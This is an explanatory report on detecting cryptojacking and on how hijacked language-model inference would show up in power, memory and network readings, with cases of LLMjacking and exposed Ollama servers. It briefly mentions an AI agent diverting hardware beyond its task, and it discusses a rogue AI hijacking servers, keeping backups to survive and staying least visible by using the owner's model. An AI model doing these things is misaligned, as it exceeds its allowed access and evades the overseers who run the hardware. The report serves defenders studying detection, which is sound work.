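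A machine that sits idle between jobs is easier to check, because the data centre's scheduling system records which jobs should be running and where. If a server draws 2,800 watts when no job is assigned to it, the load is suspicious, even though the same draw would be normal during a scheduled job. Operators can make this comparison without knowing what mining looks like, but it fails if the records are incomplete or if users often start work outside the schedule.

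### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia tried to recognise mining on the graphics card itself, though to discourage buyers from mining rather than to catch intruders. In 2021 it designed the GeForce RTX 3060 to mine ether at half speed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes the limiter as a combination of changes to the hardware, the card's built-in software and the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the card. The limiter had to distinguish mining from games so that it could slow one without slowing the other.

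Nvidia was the first to break the mining limiter, when it released a test driver containing code for internal use that removed the limit on some computers. It withdrew the driver, but copies were already available on other websites. Nvidia still extended the limiter to most of its RTX 3000 cards.

Makers of mining software then worked on ways around Nvidia's limiter. The program NBMiner restored about 70% of full speed, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Miners could also get a card's full output by mining two currencies at once, which suggests that the limiter responded to a particular kind of calculation rather than to heavy use in general. TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* reports that the mining company NiceHash announced a complete bypass more than a year after the limited cards went on sale,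 and that several outlets confirmed it. On an RTX 3080 Ti, the speed rose from 85–88 million guesses per second to 117 million, though some owners of other models saw no improvement.

Nvidia had advantages that few defenders have. It designed the chip, wrote the driver and needed to recognise only a few well-known calculations. But the people who ran the cards wanted to defeat the limiter, and they could test new software on their own machines as often as they liked. The owner of a hijacked server would want such a limiter to work, but the intruder could still install mining software with a built-in bypass. The limiter would therefore probably have protected the owner only until those bypasses became common.

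Nvidia's hashrate limiter partly worked, reducing mining speeds for many users for a year or more. In October 2022, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* reported that a new driver had apparently removed the limiter without mentioning it in the release notes. There are two plausible explanations. TechPowerUp thought Nvidia wanted to sell its remaining cards, while eTeknix's *Nvidia Removes LHR Restrictions* linked the change to Ethereum's move away from proof of work the month before.

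## Detecting and blocking mining-pool traffic

An intruder who gets a miner past every check on the host still has to collect the reward, which usually means staying in contact with a mining pool. That traffic crosses a network the intruder may not control.

### What the miner and the pool send each other

Most pools use Stratum, a protocol for exchanging short text messages. According to *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol* (2017), Stratum replaced the older getwork protocol because it let miners fetch jobs more reliably and efficiently.

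The miner logs in first, often with the address of the wallet that will receive the coins. The pool replies with a job, which contains a job number, the data to hash and a target. When a guess meets the target, the miner returns the job number, the number it added to the data and the resulting hash. The pool checks the result, confirms it and credits the account. The miner keeps guessing until the pool sends another job, typically because someone has added a block to the chain and made the old job worthless.

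A miner keeps its connection to the pool open because disconnecting between results could make it miss a new job and waste its guesses. Xi, Fu and colleagues (2025) add in *MineShark* that income grows with the number of results the pool confirms, which is why these connections can last a long time. The messages are also small and regular. Jobs are almost identical in length because they share a format, and the same is true of results.

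How often a miner sends results reveals little about how much computing it does, because the pool can set harder targets for faster machines. If a laptop makes 1,000 guesses per second and one guess in 30,000 meets its target, it sends a result about every 30 seconds. A server that makes 100,000 guesses per second sends results at the same rate if one guess in 3 million meets its target. A detector therefore has to look for the pattern of the messages, because even a very large miner may send few of them.

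### Recognising a miner from its packets

In *Cryptomining Makes Noise*, Caprolu, Raponi and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program could recognise this pattern without reading the messages. They mined Bitcoin, Monero and Bytecoin, a currency similar to Monero, on one laptop and recorded the packets (the small units in which networks carry data). For comparison, they recorded traffic from a Skype call, a YouTube video and ordinary office work. They repeated the recordings through two commercial VPNs, which encrypt a computer's traffic and relay it through their own servers.

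The Monero miner took more than four hours to receive 832 packets, with a median size of 131 bytes. If all were that size, they would total about 109 kilobytes, less than many photographs. During the Skype call, by contrast, a packet typically arrived every 19 milliseconds.

Caprolu and colleagues described each packet by its size, the time since the previous packet, and the average and variability of both over five packets. They trained a set of decision trees to vote on which program had produced each packet. Without a VPN, the trees correctly labelled 98–99% of the packets that the miners received, and they mislabelled fewer than 0.2% of other packets as any one currency's. At the typical rate, five Monero packets took about 70 seconds to arrive, whereas many miners last for days or weeks.

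Through one of the VPNs, the share of correct labels fell to 77–79%. A correct label had to identify the currency and the VPN as well as the mining. The trees labelled about 20% of the Bitcoin miner's packets as Monero or Bytecoin mining through the same VPN, so a network administrator would still have found the miner.

The main result is an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. This score combines the share of mining that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The result counts miners and full nodes together, though full nodes store a currency's whole chain of blocks and produce much more traffic than miners. In the test on incoming traffic, the trees recognised 97.3% of the packets from these programs and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary packets. Half of the packets in the test came from cryptocurrency programs. That share would be much smaller on a company network, so a much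 larger share of the alarms would be false, as with the hardware detectors.

The test was also easier than it looks, because Caprolu and colleagues randomly divided packets from the same recordings between training and testing. Each packet's description included averages over its neighbours, so a test packet could share much of its description with a training packet. The comparison also left out programs that resemble miners more closely than YouTube does, such as monitoring software that sends a short status report every ten seconds.

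### Connection summaries and a ten-month trial

Recording every packet on a large network is expensive, so many organisations keep only a summary of each connection, which lists the two addresses, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. In *Detecting cryptocurrency miners with NetFlow/IPFIX network measurements*, Muñoz and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on such summaries and reported accuracy similar to methods that read the packets' contents, at a lower cost.

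*Hardening Stratum* reports that someone with only the connection records in an internet provider's logs could accurately work out what a Bitcoin miner earned. The paper treats this as a threat to honest miners' privacy, but the finding also means that a defender can learn a lot about a hijacked server without reading its messages.

Xi and colleagues tested their detector, MineShark, for ten months on real traffic from a campus network that carried up to 10 gigabits per second. MineShark first looks for repeated messages whose sizes and order are typical of mining. It then compares the suspicious connections with each other and contacts the servers most likely to be pools, as a miner would. A server that replies with a mining job is almost certainly a pool.

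MineShark found connections to 105 pools before the commercial security systems on the same network blocked them, and 17.6% of what it found was encrypted. Its second stage automatically removed more than 99.3% of the first stage's false alarms. This stage works because ordinary web servers don't hand out mining jobs, even when their traffic resembles a pool's. The trial couldn't measure how many miners MineShark missed, because nobody knew how many were on the network.

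In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) also contact suspected pools to confirm them. They report an F1 score of 0.99 for their classifier and say the confirmation step cuts false positives from an industry average of around 30% to below 5%. Their evidence is weaker than MineShark's because they trained and tested the classifier on roughly equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic. The ordinary traffic came from a 2017 collection that covers just 25 users.

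Traffic also can't show whether a computer's owner agreed to the mining. Feng, Li and Sisodia (2022) point out that network-based methods can hardly distinguish cryptojacking from mining by a legitimate user. A company that forbids all mining can ignore the difference. Campus administrators can trace the connection to a device, and a miner on a student's laptop calls for a different response than one on the university's server.

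### Blocklists, intermediaries and encryption

The simplest defence is a firewall that blocks known pools by domain name or IP address, though its list goes out of date as easily as a browser blocklist.

Some intruders hide the pool behind an alias, a domain name of their own that leads to the pool's server. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) found 215 such aliases, 176 of them for a single pool. An alias gets past a blocklist of pool domain names, but the connection still goes to the pool's IP address, which a firewall can also block. Aliases also helped the researchers identify the most profitable operation in their study, because many of its otherwise unconnected miners used the same few aliases.

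Only 1.1% of the operations studied used aliases, compared with 27% of those that had mined more than 10,000 monero. Aliases may have helped these larger operations last, but operators with more income to protect also have more reason to set them up.

A relay server, or proxy, like the one PURPLEURCHIN used hides the pool's name and address from the victim's network. However, a defender who identifies the proxy from one infected machine can then find and block other infected machines that contact it.

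Most pools now offer encryption, according to Shi and colleagues. It hides the wallet address and the text of the jobs, but not the destination, the duration of the connection, or the approximate size, timing and order of the messages.

An operator who controls both the miner and the proxy could change the messages between them. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) describes this as the main weakness of network detectors, because each depends on the protocol it was trained on. Changing the mining calculation is much harder, since the currency's whole network has to adopt the change.

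Even with a different protocol, the miner has to receive updates about new blocks promptly, roughly 720 times a day for Monero. An earlier detector, MineHunter, looks for traffic that coincides with new blocks, though Xi and colleagues consider it less accurate and less robust than their own detector.

Mining without a pool would be more noticeable. The host would have to exchange blocks and transactions with other computers on the currency's network, or get them from a machine that does. In the recordings by Caprolu and colleagues, a Monero full node received about 100 times as many packets per second as the Monero miner. A small operator mining alone would also have to wait years for a reward.

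### Banning the account that collects the money

Pools can stop paying illicit miners, which a firewall can't do. Many pools also publish the payments made to each wallet, which are good evidence of how much illicit miners earn. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil extracted wallet addresses from about 1.2 million malicious mining programs collected between 2007 and 2019 and looked up the payments. They grouped the programs into 2,235 operations that mined Monero. Together, these operations had received about 741,000 monero, or at least 4.37% of the monero in circulation.

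The coins were worth about $58 million when the pools paid them out, though the criminals may have sold them at other prices. Ten operations received 60% of this total. The true total was probably higher, since some pools don't publish payments. The programs used 4,980 different email addresses as account names at one of these pools, MinerGate.

In September 2018, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the most profitable operation's wallets to the largest pools, and the following month one pool banned two of the wallets. Miners had connected to them from 5,352 and 8,099 IP addresses, a rough indication of how many machines a single ban can affect. The operator moved to another pool, but the payments still fell considerably. Monero had also changed its mining calculation that October, so the fall can't be attributed to the ban alone. A second operation also switched pools after a ban and continued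 to earn money after Monero's October change.

Some pools also refused to ban reported wallets, and even a cooperative one banned only wallets with many connections. An operator who routed all their machines through a few proxies would appear to have only a few miners. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil concluded that reporting wallets wasn't an effective countermeasure.

The study describes changes to the mining calculation as a more promising countermeasure. Monero made three between April 2018 and March 2019. Each change required miners to update their software, which is easy on one's own computer but harder on thousands of hijacked ones. The study says about 72%, 89% and 96% of operations stopped at the three changes, but its table suggests that these are running totals. If so, about 61% of the operations still active after the first change stopped by the second, and about two-thirds of the remainder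 stopped by the third.

Some of those operations would have ended anyway. The data end only weeks after the third change, so others may have been slow to update. An outdated miner can also keep running and using electricity that the victim pays for, even though it earns the operator nothing.

### Akamai's attempt to stop the miners

In June 2025, Akamai described a more aggressive method that uses the pools' rules. Pools spend time checking results, so most temporarily ban anyone who submits many invalid ones. Akamai's researchers connected to a criminal's proxy as if they were another infected machine and sent invalid results, which the proxy passed on to the pool. The pool then banned the proxy, and every machine behind it lost its source of work.

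Akamai tried this on an operation that had been running for six years. The main proxy's hash rate dropped from 3.3 million guesses per second to zero. Akamai says the operation's income fell 76%, from almost $50,000 a year to $12,000. The main proxy had brought in about $26,000 a year, so losing it would explain a fall of only about 52%. Akamai doesn't account for the rest, and nobody else has confirmed the figures.

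In Akamai's laboratory demonstration, processor use on the infected machine fell from 100% to 0% when the ban took effect. The ban is better for the victim than changing the mining calculation, which can leave a useless miner running. But the machine is still infected, and the miner could start again if the operator finds another pool.

Proxies make this method possible because they concentrate many machines behind one address. Where infected machines connected directly to a pool, Akamai instead logged in many times with the criminal's wallet address, triggering a rule that bans a wallet for an hour if it has more than 1,000 miners. Mining stopped, but recovered once Akamai stopped logging in. Someone could do the same to an honest miner, although Akamai argues that honest miners can recover quickly by changing their wallet or internet address.

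### The outside contacts a language model would need

A miner has to communicate with an outside party because its guesses have no value until the network accepts a block. A language model's output, by contrast, can be useful where it is produced. Once the weights and a folder of documents are on a server, the model could summarise them for a week without contacting another machine. No pool has to issue, check or pay for the work, so the traffic patterns that expose miners wouldn't appear.

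Most reasons for hijacking a server would still require some outside contact. Someone who sold cheap access to the model would have to receive customers' requests and send back replies. A rogue AI would need to reach websites, email services or other people's computers to act in the world. It would need accounts and a means of payment to rent more machines, and it would probably need contact with a copy or a backup elsewhere to survive the loss of one host.

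These contacts have no common protocol or regular timing. One task might require 50 web requests in a minute and the next might require none for an hour. Many of the requests would go to well-known services that companies can't easily block. A detector trained on Stratum would not recognise this traffic, and defenders could not confirm a suspicion by requesting a mining job from the server at the other end.

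A stricter firewall that allows only necessary connections would help more. For example, an accounting server may need to contact only a backup service and a source of software updates. If its firewall refuses everything else, the server can't reach a mining pool, a customer or an email service. The refused connections can also raise an alert, similar to the firewall alert in the case of an experimental AI agent called ROME. This rule is much harder to apply to a machine used for AI research, because programmers regularly download models, data and code from many places.

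Outside companies could also intervene, but each would control only part of what the model needs. An email provider could close the model's account, and a cloud provider could shut down a machine the model had rented, but the model could keep running on the hijacked server. By contrast, a mining pool that bans a wallet cuts off the income from every machine mining for that wallet, even if the pool doesn't know where the machines are.

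## How language-model inference would look on the same hardware

A language model on a stolen machine might run for days without the regular traffic that exposes a miner, but it would still take up memory and use electricity. The amounts would depend on the model's size and how many requests it handled at once. A miner repeats one calculation for as long as it runs, whereas a model processes each prompt, then generates a reply, and is idle when it has no requests.

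### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It first reads the whole prompt in one pass, a phase called prefill, and then writes the reply one token at a time, a phase called decode. For each new token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory again, together with a cache of results from earlier tokens. Memory speed therefore limits decode, as *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) explains.

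Nvidia's H200, a graphics processor for data centres, can do at most 989 trillion calculations and read at most 4.8 trillion bytes per second, according to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026). That is about 206 calculations for each byte it reads. If each of a model's weights takes up two bytes and each token needs two calculations per weight, decode for a single request does only one calculation per byte. The arithmetic circuits then do useful work at no more than about 0.5% of their top speed. In prefill, the processor can use each weight it reads for every token in the prompt, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

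Suppose a model with 4 billion parameters reads a 4,096-token prompt and writes a 500-token reply. At the H200's top speeds, processing the prompt (prefill) takes about 0.03 seconds of calculation, and writing the reply (decode) takes 0.83 seconds of reading from memory. Real software is slower at both stages, but decode still takes most of the time.

The utilisation reading doesn't show this difference. It usually measures the share of time the graphics processor is running any work at all, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out, so a processor that is mostly waiting for memory can still show 100%. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) finds a similar problem with a more detailed measure that engineers often use.

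Utilisation can also read low. Ma and colleagues saw it stay below 50% while their models generated 1,000-token replies, because their software sent the processor one small piece of work at a time and left it idle in between. The same model could therefore make a processor look fully busy or half idle, depending on the software that runs it.

### How much power each phase uses

In 2023, Patel and colleagues at Microsoft used measurements from the company's data centres to describe how the two phases differ in power use. According to the summary of that work in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), training left about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, and inference left about 21%.

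More recent measurements mostly show the same pattern within a single reply. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) recorded a power spike on an Nvidia H100 as the model read the prompt (prefill), then a lower level that rose and fell slightly with each token it generated (decode). In *AIMeter* (2025), prefill peaked nearly 90 watts above decode. But *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text on small devices, found about the same average power in both phases, because reading from memory also takes a lot of power. An initial spike is therefore not a dependable sign of inference on every machine.

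Power draw depends more on the number of simultaneous requests. In tests by Ma and colleagues, an H200 drew 147–292 watts, less than half its 700-watt rating, when it handled one request at a time or produced short replies to as many as 32 at once. It came close to 700 watts only when some of the models produced long replies to many requests at once. The tests used small models, with about 4 billion parameters, on a single processor.

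Vercellino and colleagues measured a much larger model, Llama-3 70B, on a server with four H100s. The server's processors drew about 420 watts when idle. At 25 requests per second, their draw levelled off near 2,800 watts, roughly 80% of their combined power rating.

A thief who resold access to many customers could therefore push a server's power draw close to that of a mining operation. A single AI agent that handled one task at a time would use much less power, and in bursts. Suppose a graphics processor draws 250 watts during a ten-second reply and idles at 75 watts for the other 50 seconds of each minute. A meter that reports one-minute averages would show a steady 104 watts, far below a miner at full speed but 39% above idle.

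### How much memory a model needs

Power rises and falls with the requests, but the weights normally stay in memory between them. The memory a model needs is:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

A model with 400 billion parameters at one byte each needs 400 gigabytes for its weights. Five processors with 80 gigabytes each would hold the weights but leave no room for anything else. In practice, someone would use a server with eight, which has 640 gigabytes and leaves 240 for working memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need ten processors. The two-byte calculation agrees with *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), which says models with 175 and 176 billion parameters each need over 350 gigabytes.

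Working memory consists largely of the cache, which grows with every token. A model with 32 layers (successive stages of calculation) that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token would need about 131 kilobytes per token, or 4.2 gigabytes for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. With 32 of these conversations at once, the cache would take up about 134 gigabytes, far more than the weights of a small model. The hardware must also read the cache for every new token, which is why long replies to many requests raised power use so much in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

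Few of the computers that cryptojackers have used could hold a 400-gigabyte language model in memory. Even the research server with four H100s in the power measurements has only 320 gigabytes of graphics memory. Mining software needs far less memory than such a model, and even RandomX runs on an ordinary home computer.

### How fast one request can run

The same numbers limit how fast a model can write. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so for one request:

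tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a processor can read from its memory each second. For the 4-billion-parameter model on an H200, the limit is 4.8 trillion bytes per second divided by 8 billion bytes of weights, or 600 tokens per second. If the 400-gigabyte model is split evenly across eight processors that each read 3 trillion bytes per second, and all eight read at the same time, the limit is 60 tokens per second. The actual speed would be lower because the processors also have to exchange results.

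Some large models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only part of their weights for each token. They can generate text faster than the formula gives for a dense model of the same size, but they usually take up just as much memory because all their weights stay loaded.

The limit applies to each request, but a server can answer many requests at once because it only has to read the weights once for all of them. Ma and colleagues found that going from one request to 32 cut the energy used per token by a factor of more than 20. An intruder with a single task would leave most of the stolen processor's capacity unused, whereas a miner can use all of it without any customers.

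### Mining and inference compared

| What the owner could observe | Mining | Language-model inference |
|---|---|---|
| Processor load | Steady, and often near the maximum | High during replies and near zero between them |
| Memory held | Little enough for a home computer | From a few gigabytes to hundreds, usually even between replies |
| Power over time | A high, flat line while the miner runs | Bursts that follow the requests, or a high level when many overlap |
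| Disk use | A few megabytes | Usually a copy of the weights |
| Initial download | A few megabytes | Gigabytes to hundreds of gigabytes, unless the host already has a model |
| Continuing traffic | Small, regular messages to a pool or proxy | Varies with the task, and is constant if several machines share one model |
| Outside dependencies | A pool and a wallet | None for work on local files, but customers, websites or accounts for most other uses |
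| Value of partial or interrupted running | The pool credits results already sent, and mining restarts in seconds | An unfinished reply may be useless, and a restart means loading the weights again |

Memory use is probably the clearest difference between mining and inference. A paused miner puts no load on the hardware and holds too little memory to attract attention. A language model may still fill a graphics processor's memory after an hour without requests, which few ordinary programs do while idle. But most owners set alerts for load rather than memory, so the evidence could go unnoticed for weeks.

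Any interruption, such as eviction by a rival miner, can force a model's operator to download the weights again. Downloading 400 gigabytes at one gigabit per second would take about 53 minutes.

### Recognising AI work from telemetry

Several research groups have tested whether a program can identify AI work from a machine's readings. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used 3,430 jobs from a university supercomputer, each of which trained one of 26 kinds of AI model. The programs it tested had to identify the kind of model from about 60 seconds of one graphics processor's readings, including utilisation, memory, temperature and power.

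The best program was right 93% of the time with readings from the middle of a job, and 83% with readings from the first minute, when many jobs are still loading data. These figures may be too high. Some jobs ran on several graphics processors and produced a set of readings for each, and Tang and colleagues don't say that they kept each job's sets together when they divided the data between training and testing. All the labelled jobs trained models, so the results don't show how well the method would recognise inference.

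Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did include inference in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They collected similar readings once a second from nine types of Nvidia graphics processor, from a laptop's to the newest data-centre models. Their program told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with 30. It also worked on a type it hadn't seen if it had learned from the other eight. A program that learned from only one type of consumer card was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre processors.

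The recordings included 264 runs of language-model inference and 36 of cryptocurrency mining, but the main test counted both as "not training". A high score on that test would therefore do little to help an owner tell whether an intruder was mining or running a model.

An outside sensor can distinguish inference from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 graphics processor and measured the current about ten million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From five seconds of measurements, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. But the test used only one processor, which ran one workload at a time, and few companies have such a probe on every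 server.

### Whether readings can show who authorised the work

A company that runs language models also needs to know whether a particular piece of inference is its own, which none of these studies tested. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) came closest, with a check that was built only from recordings of a machine's permitted work and flags anything different. Kimpson recorded an H200's supply current while it was idle, reading prompts and writing replies, then ran undeclared training on it. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training. When training alternated with permitted inference, the alarm typically started three seconds after the training began.

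The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate an eight-processor server would produce about 22 false alarms a day. The test also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and did not include a second inference service.

In another test, Kimpson left prompt reading out of the examples of permitted work, and the check flagged every sample of prompt reading. A check that can tell the two phases of one model apart might also detect an intruder running a different model. The same sensitivity could cause false alarms whenever the owner installed a new model or customers started sending longer prompts.

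If the intruder uses the owner's own model, no physical measurement can reveal who sent a request, because the processor does the same work for anyone. The evidence must come from records of logins, access keys and requests. An owner could try to check those records against the electricity used, since *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that energy use rises in proportion to the length of the output. But energy per token can vary 20-fold with the number of simultaneous requests, so the check would help only if the records showed how many ran together. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes more generally that power readings alone set only a weak limit on how much undeclared work a machine could have done.

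### An ordinary office server

Suppose the company's accounting server from the earlier example has 64 gigabytes of memory, no graphics processor, and a memory bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second. It can't hold a 400-gigabyte model. A model with 8 billion parameters at one byte each would fit, but the server could generate only about six tokens per second. A 500-word reply would take nearly two minutes, using Vercellino and colleagues' rule of thumb of 1.33 tokens per English word.

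The owner could see an eight-gigabyte download, a file of the same size and a similar rise in memory use. Processor load would rise too, because operating systems count a processor core as busy while it waits for memory. If the model ran around the clock, the load graph could look much like the miner's, and the technician might blame it on the same backup job.

Electricity use would also rise. Vercellino and colleagues tested a server whose two CPUs each drew 64 watts when idle and 339 watts under a stress test. An office server has smaller processors, but the proportional rise could be similar. Inference on this host would be about as visible as mining while it ran, and its download and memory use would be easier to spot.

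### An idle graphics workstation

An architect's workstation with a 32-gigabyte graphics card is a more useful machine to hijack. A model with 24 billion parameters at one byte each would fit, with some room for the cache. If nobody works at night, the card should be nearly idle then, so even short bursts of power use would be unusual. Memory use would be more obvious, since it would jump to at least 24 gigabytes and stay there.

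The architect might discover the problem the next morning without checking any readings. A design program that needs 12 gigabytes of the card's memory could slow down badly or fail to start. A miner would also slow the program, but would be less likely to leave it without enough memory.

The instruments for checking such a machine are cheap. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) used Nvidia's standard monitoring tool to read a consumer card's power twice a second while it ran language models. Rahman and Tajdari also used a household smart plug to check a desktop graphics card's power readings. A plug would still show the extra electricity if an intruder had falsified the tool's readings, as SANSAR's operator did. But few companies collect readings from a workstation overnight, and someone who heard the fan might assume that the architect had left a rendering job running.

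### A busy AI server

On a server that already runs language models for customers, inference, large downloads and full memory are all normal. Whether extra inference would show in the power reading depends on how busy the server is. In measurements by Vercellino and colleagues, raising the rate from 10 to 20 requests per second changed the power more than raising it from 100 to 1,000. Once the server is saturated, additional requests barely change the power reading but make the owner's customers wait longer, and an engineer might well respond by ordering another server.

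Unexpected power use is easier to spot during quiet hours. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a data centre using demand patterns from Microsoft's Azure, in which requests rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. If a server with four H100s should be almost idle at 3 a.m. but draws 2,000 watts instead of about 420, the owner has good reason to check the request records. A service with customers in many time zones has no quiet hours.

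An intruder's own model would also need free memory. Llama-3 70B at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 of that server's 320 gigabytes, but software that serves models often reserves most of the rest for its cache. A second large model might fail to start, or it might cause memory errors in the owner's service. An intruder who uses the model already on the server avoids both problems and downloads no weights. This is the least visible case on any of the three hosts, and mining has no close equivalent, because an intruder who mines always has to bring a mining program.

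### Small models and models split across machines

Smaller models leave less obvious physical signs. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up four gigabytes, which fits on a laptop graphics card with six gigabytes of memory. A download of that size could pass for a software update or a film. Smaller models generally do worse on difficult tasks, so how visible hijacked inference would be depends partly on what the operator wants the model to do.

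Several weaker machines can also share one large model. In *Petals* (2022), a system for volunteers, each machine holds some of the model's layers. The user's computer finds a chain of machines that together hold every layer, and each token's intermediate results pass along the chain. The 2023 study of inference over the internet, which describes the same system, found that for models with more than 50 billion parameters, splitting the model this way can be faster than repeatedly loading layers from one computer's disk or main memory.

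Splitting a model this way makes it much slower. Petals ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM at about one token per second on consumer graphics cards, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026). At that speed, a 500-token reply would take more than eight minutes. Eight H200s in one server have a theoretical limit of about 109 tokens per second for a model of that size. *Parallax* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the lack of a central system for assigning requests to machines, and describes a newer design that has one. Its tests on volunteers' machines used models with at most tens of billions of parameters.

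Splitting a model across machines would also create network traffic that neither a miner nor a model on one host produces. BLOOM's 350 gigabytes would need at least 15 24-gigabyte cards. If each machine passed on 30 kilobytes per token, at one token per second, each connection would carry about 430 megabytes in four hours, roughly 4,000 times what the Monero miner in the laptop recordings received in a similar time. Office computers that normally contact only servers would exchange data with each other or with strangers' machines at regular intervals around the clock.

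The chain also depends on every machine in it. If an owner switches one off, the others can't finish the next token until a replacement has loaded the missing layers and rebuilt its part of the cache. A group of fifteen mining machines that lost one, by contrast, would continue at 14/15 of its previous speed.

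## Known cases of AI computing used without permission

The signs that an unsuspecting owner could notice depend on how someone takes the computing. In LLMjacking, an outsider sends requests to a model that the victim already runs or pays for. An intruder could instead install their own model on the victim's hardware. An AI agent can also divert hardware that its developers gave it for another job. Public reports describe many cases of LLMjacking and at least one of an agent diverting hardware. There appears to be no well-documented case of an intruder keeping their own large language model running on a victim's machine.

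### Stolen access to cloud models

Sysdig introduced the term LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who stole cloud credentials from a system with a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. Their script checked whether credentials gave access to any of ten AI services, including Amazon Bedrock and OpenAI. They also seemed to be using a proxy that passes customers' requests to many stolen accounts, so they probably planned to sell access.

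AWS's activity log recorded the intruders' first steps, which were test requests containing a deliberate error. Bedrock rejected the requests without running a model, but the type of rejection showed whether the account could use one. A customer could set an alert for such requests because its own programs would rarely make them, as with the free tests in the 2025 AWS mining campaign.

That log doesn't include the prompts or the replies. Customers must turn on separate logging to record them, and the intruders checked whether it was on. According to Brucato, the developers of the proxy say the proxy won't use any AWS key with logging enabled. Full logging might therefore drive these resellers away before it recorded much of what they did.

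Sysdig's own researchers noticed the activity, apparently in an account they had prepared for the purpose, since Brucato mentions choosing its logging settings to capture as much as possible. The report doesn't give the time between the first request and its discovery. It also doesn't include a real victim's bill. The widely repeated figure of $46,000 a day is a worst case for Claude 2, a model made by Anthropic:

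500,000 tokens per minute × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens = $46,080 per day

This assumes that the thief uses the whole quota in four regions, day and night. At that rate, the company in the earlier budget example, which normally spends $10,000 a month, would pass its $12,000 alert in under six hours, though the charges might take longer to appear.

CyberInsider reports that Sysdig later raised its estimate to over $100,000 a day for a more expensive model, but actual use may be much lower. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on 11 July 2024, or about one per second. To reach Brucato's worst case, those requests would have to average about 34,000 tokens each, or roughly 25,000 words. If they averaged 1,000 tokens at Claude 2's price, the day's requests would cost $1,360, and the same company would take six and a half days to reach its alert. A company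 that already used Bedrock heavily might never reach one. MSSP Alert, a news site for companies that manage other firms' security, quotes a warning that unusual logins or jumps in resource use may be the only obvious signs of LLMjacking.

### Open model servers

A thief doesn't need a stolen login if the owner has left a model server open to the internet. The model server Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but the owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. It has no built-in login. It also doesn't charge for requests, so a stranger's use won't produce a bill from an AI provider.

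SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, counted 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The scans found 36% of them only once, but about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. These would be far more useful to someone who wanted to run a model for weeks. A group of 5,000 capable servers was available 87% of the time on average.

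Most of the servers probably couldn't run the largest models. The most common model size was 8–14 billion parameters, and nearly three-quarters of the model copies used a format that stores each parameter in about half a byte. In that format, the weights of a model of the most common size take up roughly 4–7 gigabytes.

The scans could show that a server was reachable, but not whether a stranger had used it. The total may also include decoys, since security companies run fake Ollama servers. Warning the owners would be hard, because SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the servers, and many others were on home internet connections.

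### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Decoys provide better evidence that people try to use these servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that decoys run by the company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. It describes a supply chain in which automated programs searched for open AI servers, other machines tested what the servers could do, and the website silver.inc sold access to more than 30 AI providers. The tests typically came two to eight hours after public scans of the same servers.

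Not all of the 35,000 sessions were attempts to steal inference. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other tools. That campaign seemed to be looking for ways into companies' internal systems. The 91,403 sessions counted on GreyNoise's fake Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026 also included other kinds of attack. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* explains that one of the two campaigns behind them tried to trick servers into contacting the attacker's computer, which requires little or no work from a model.

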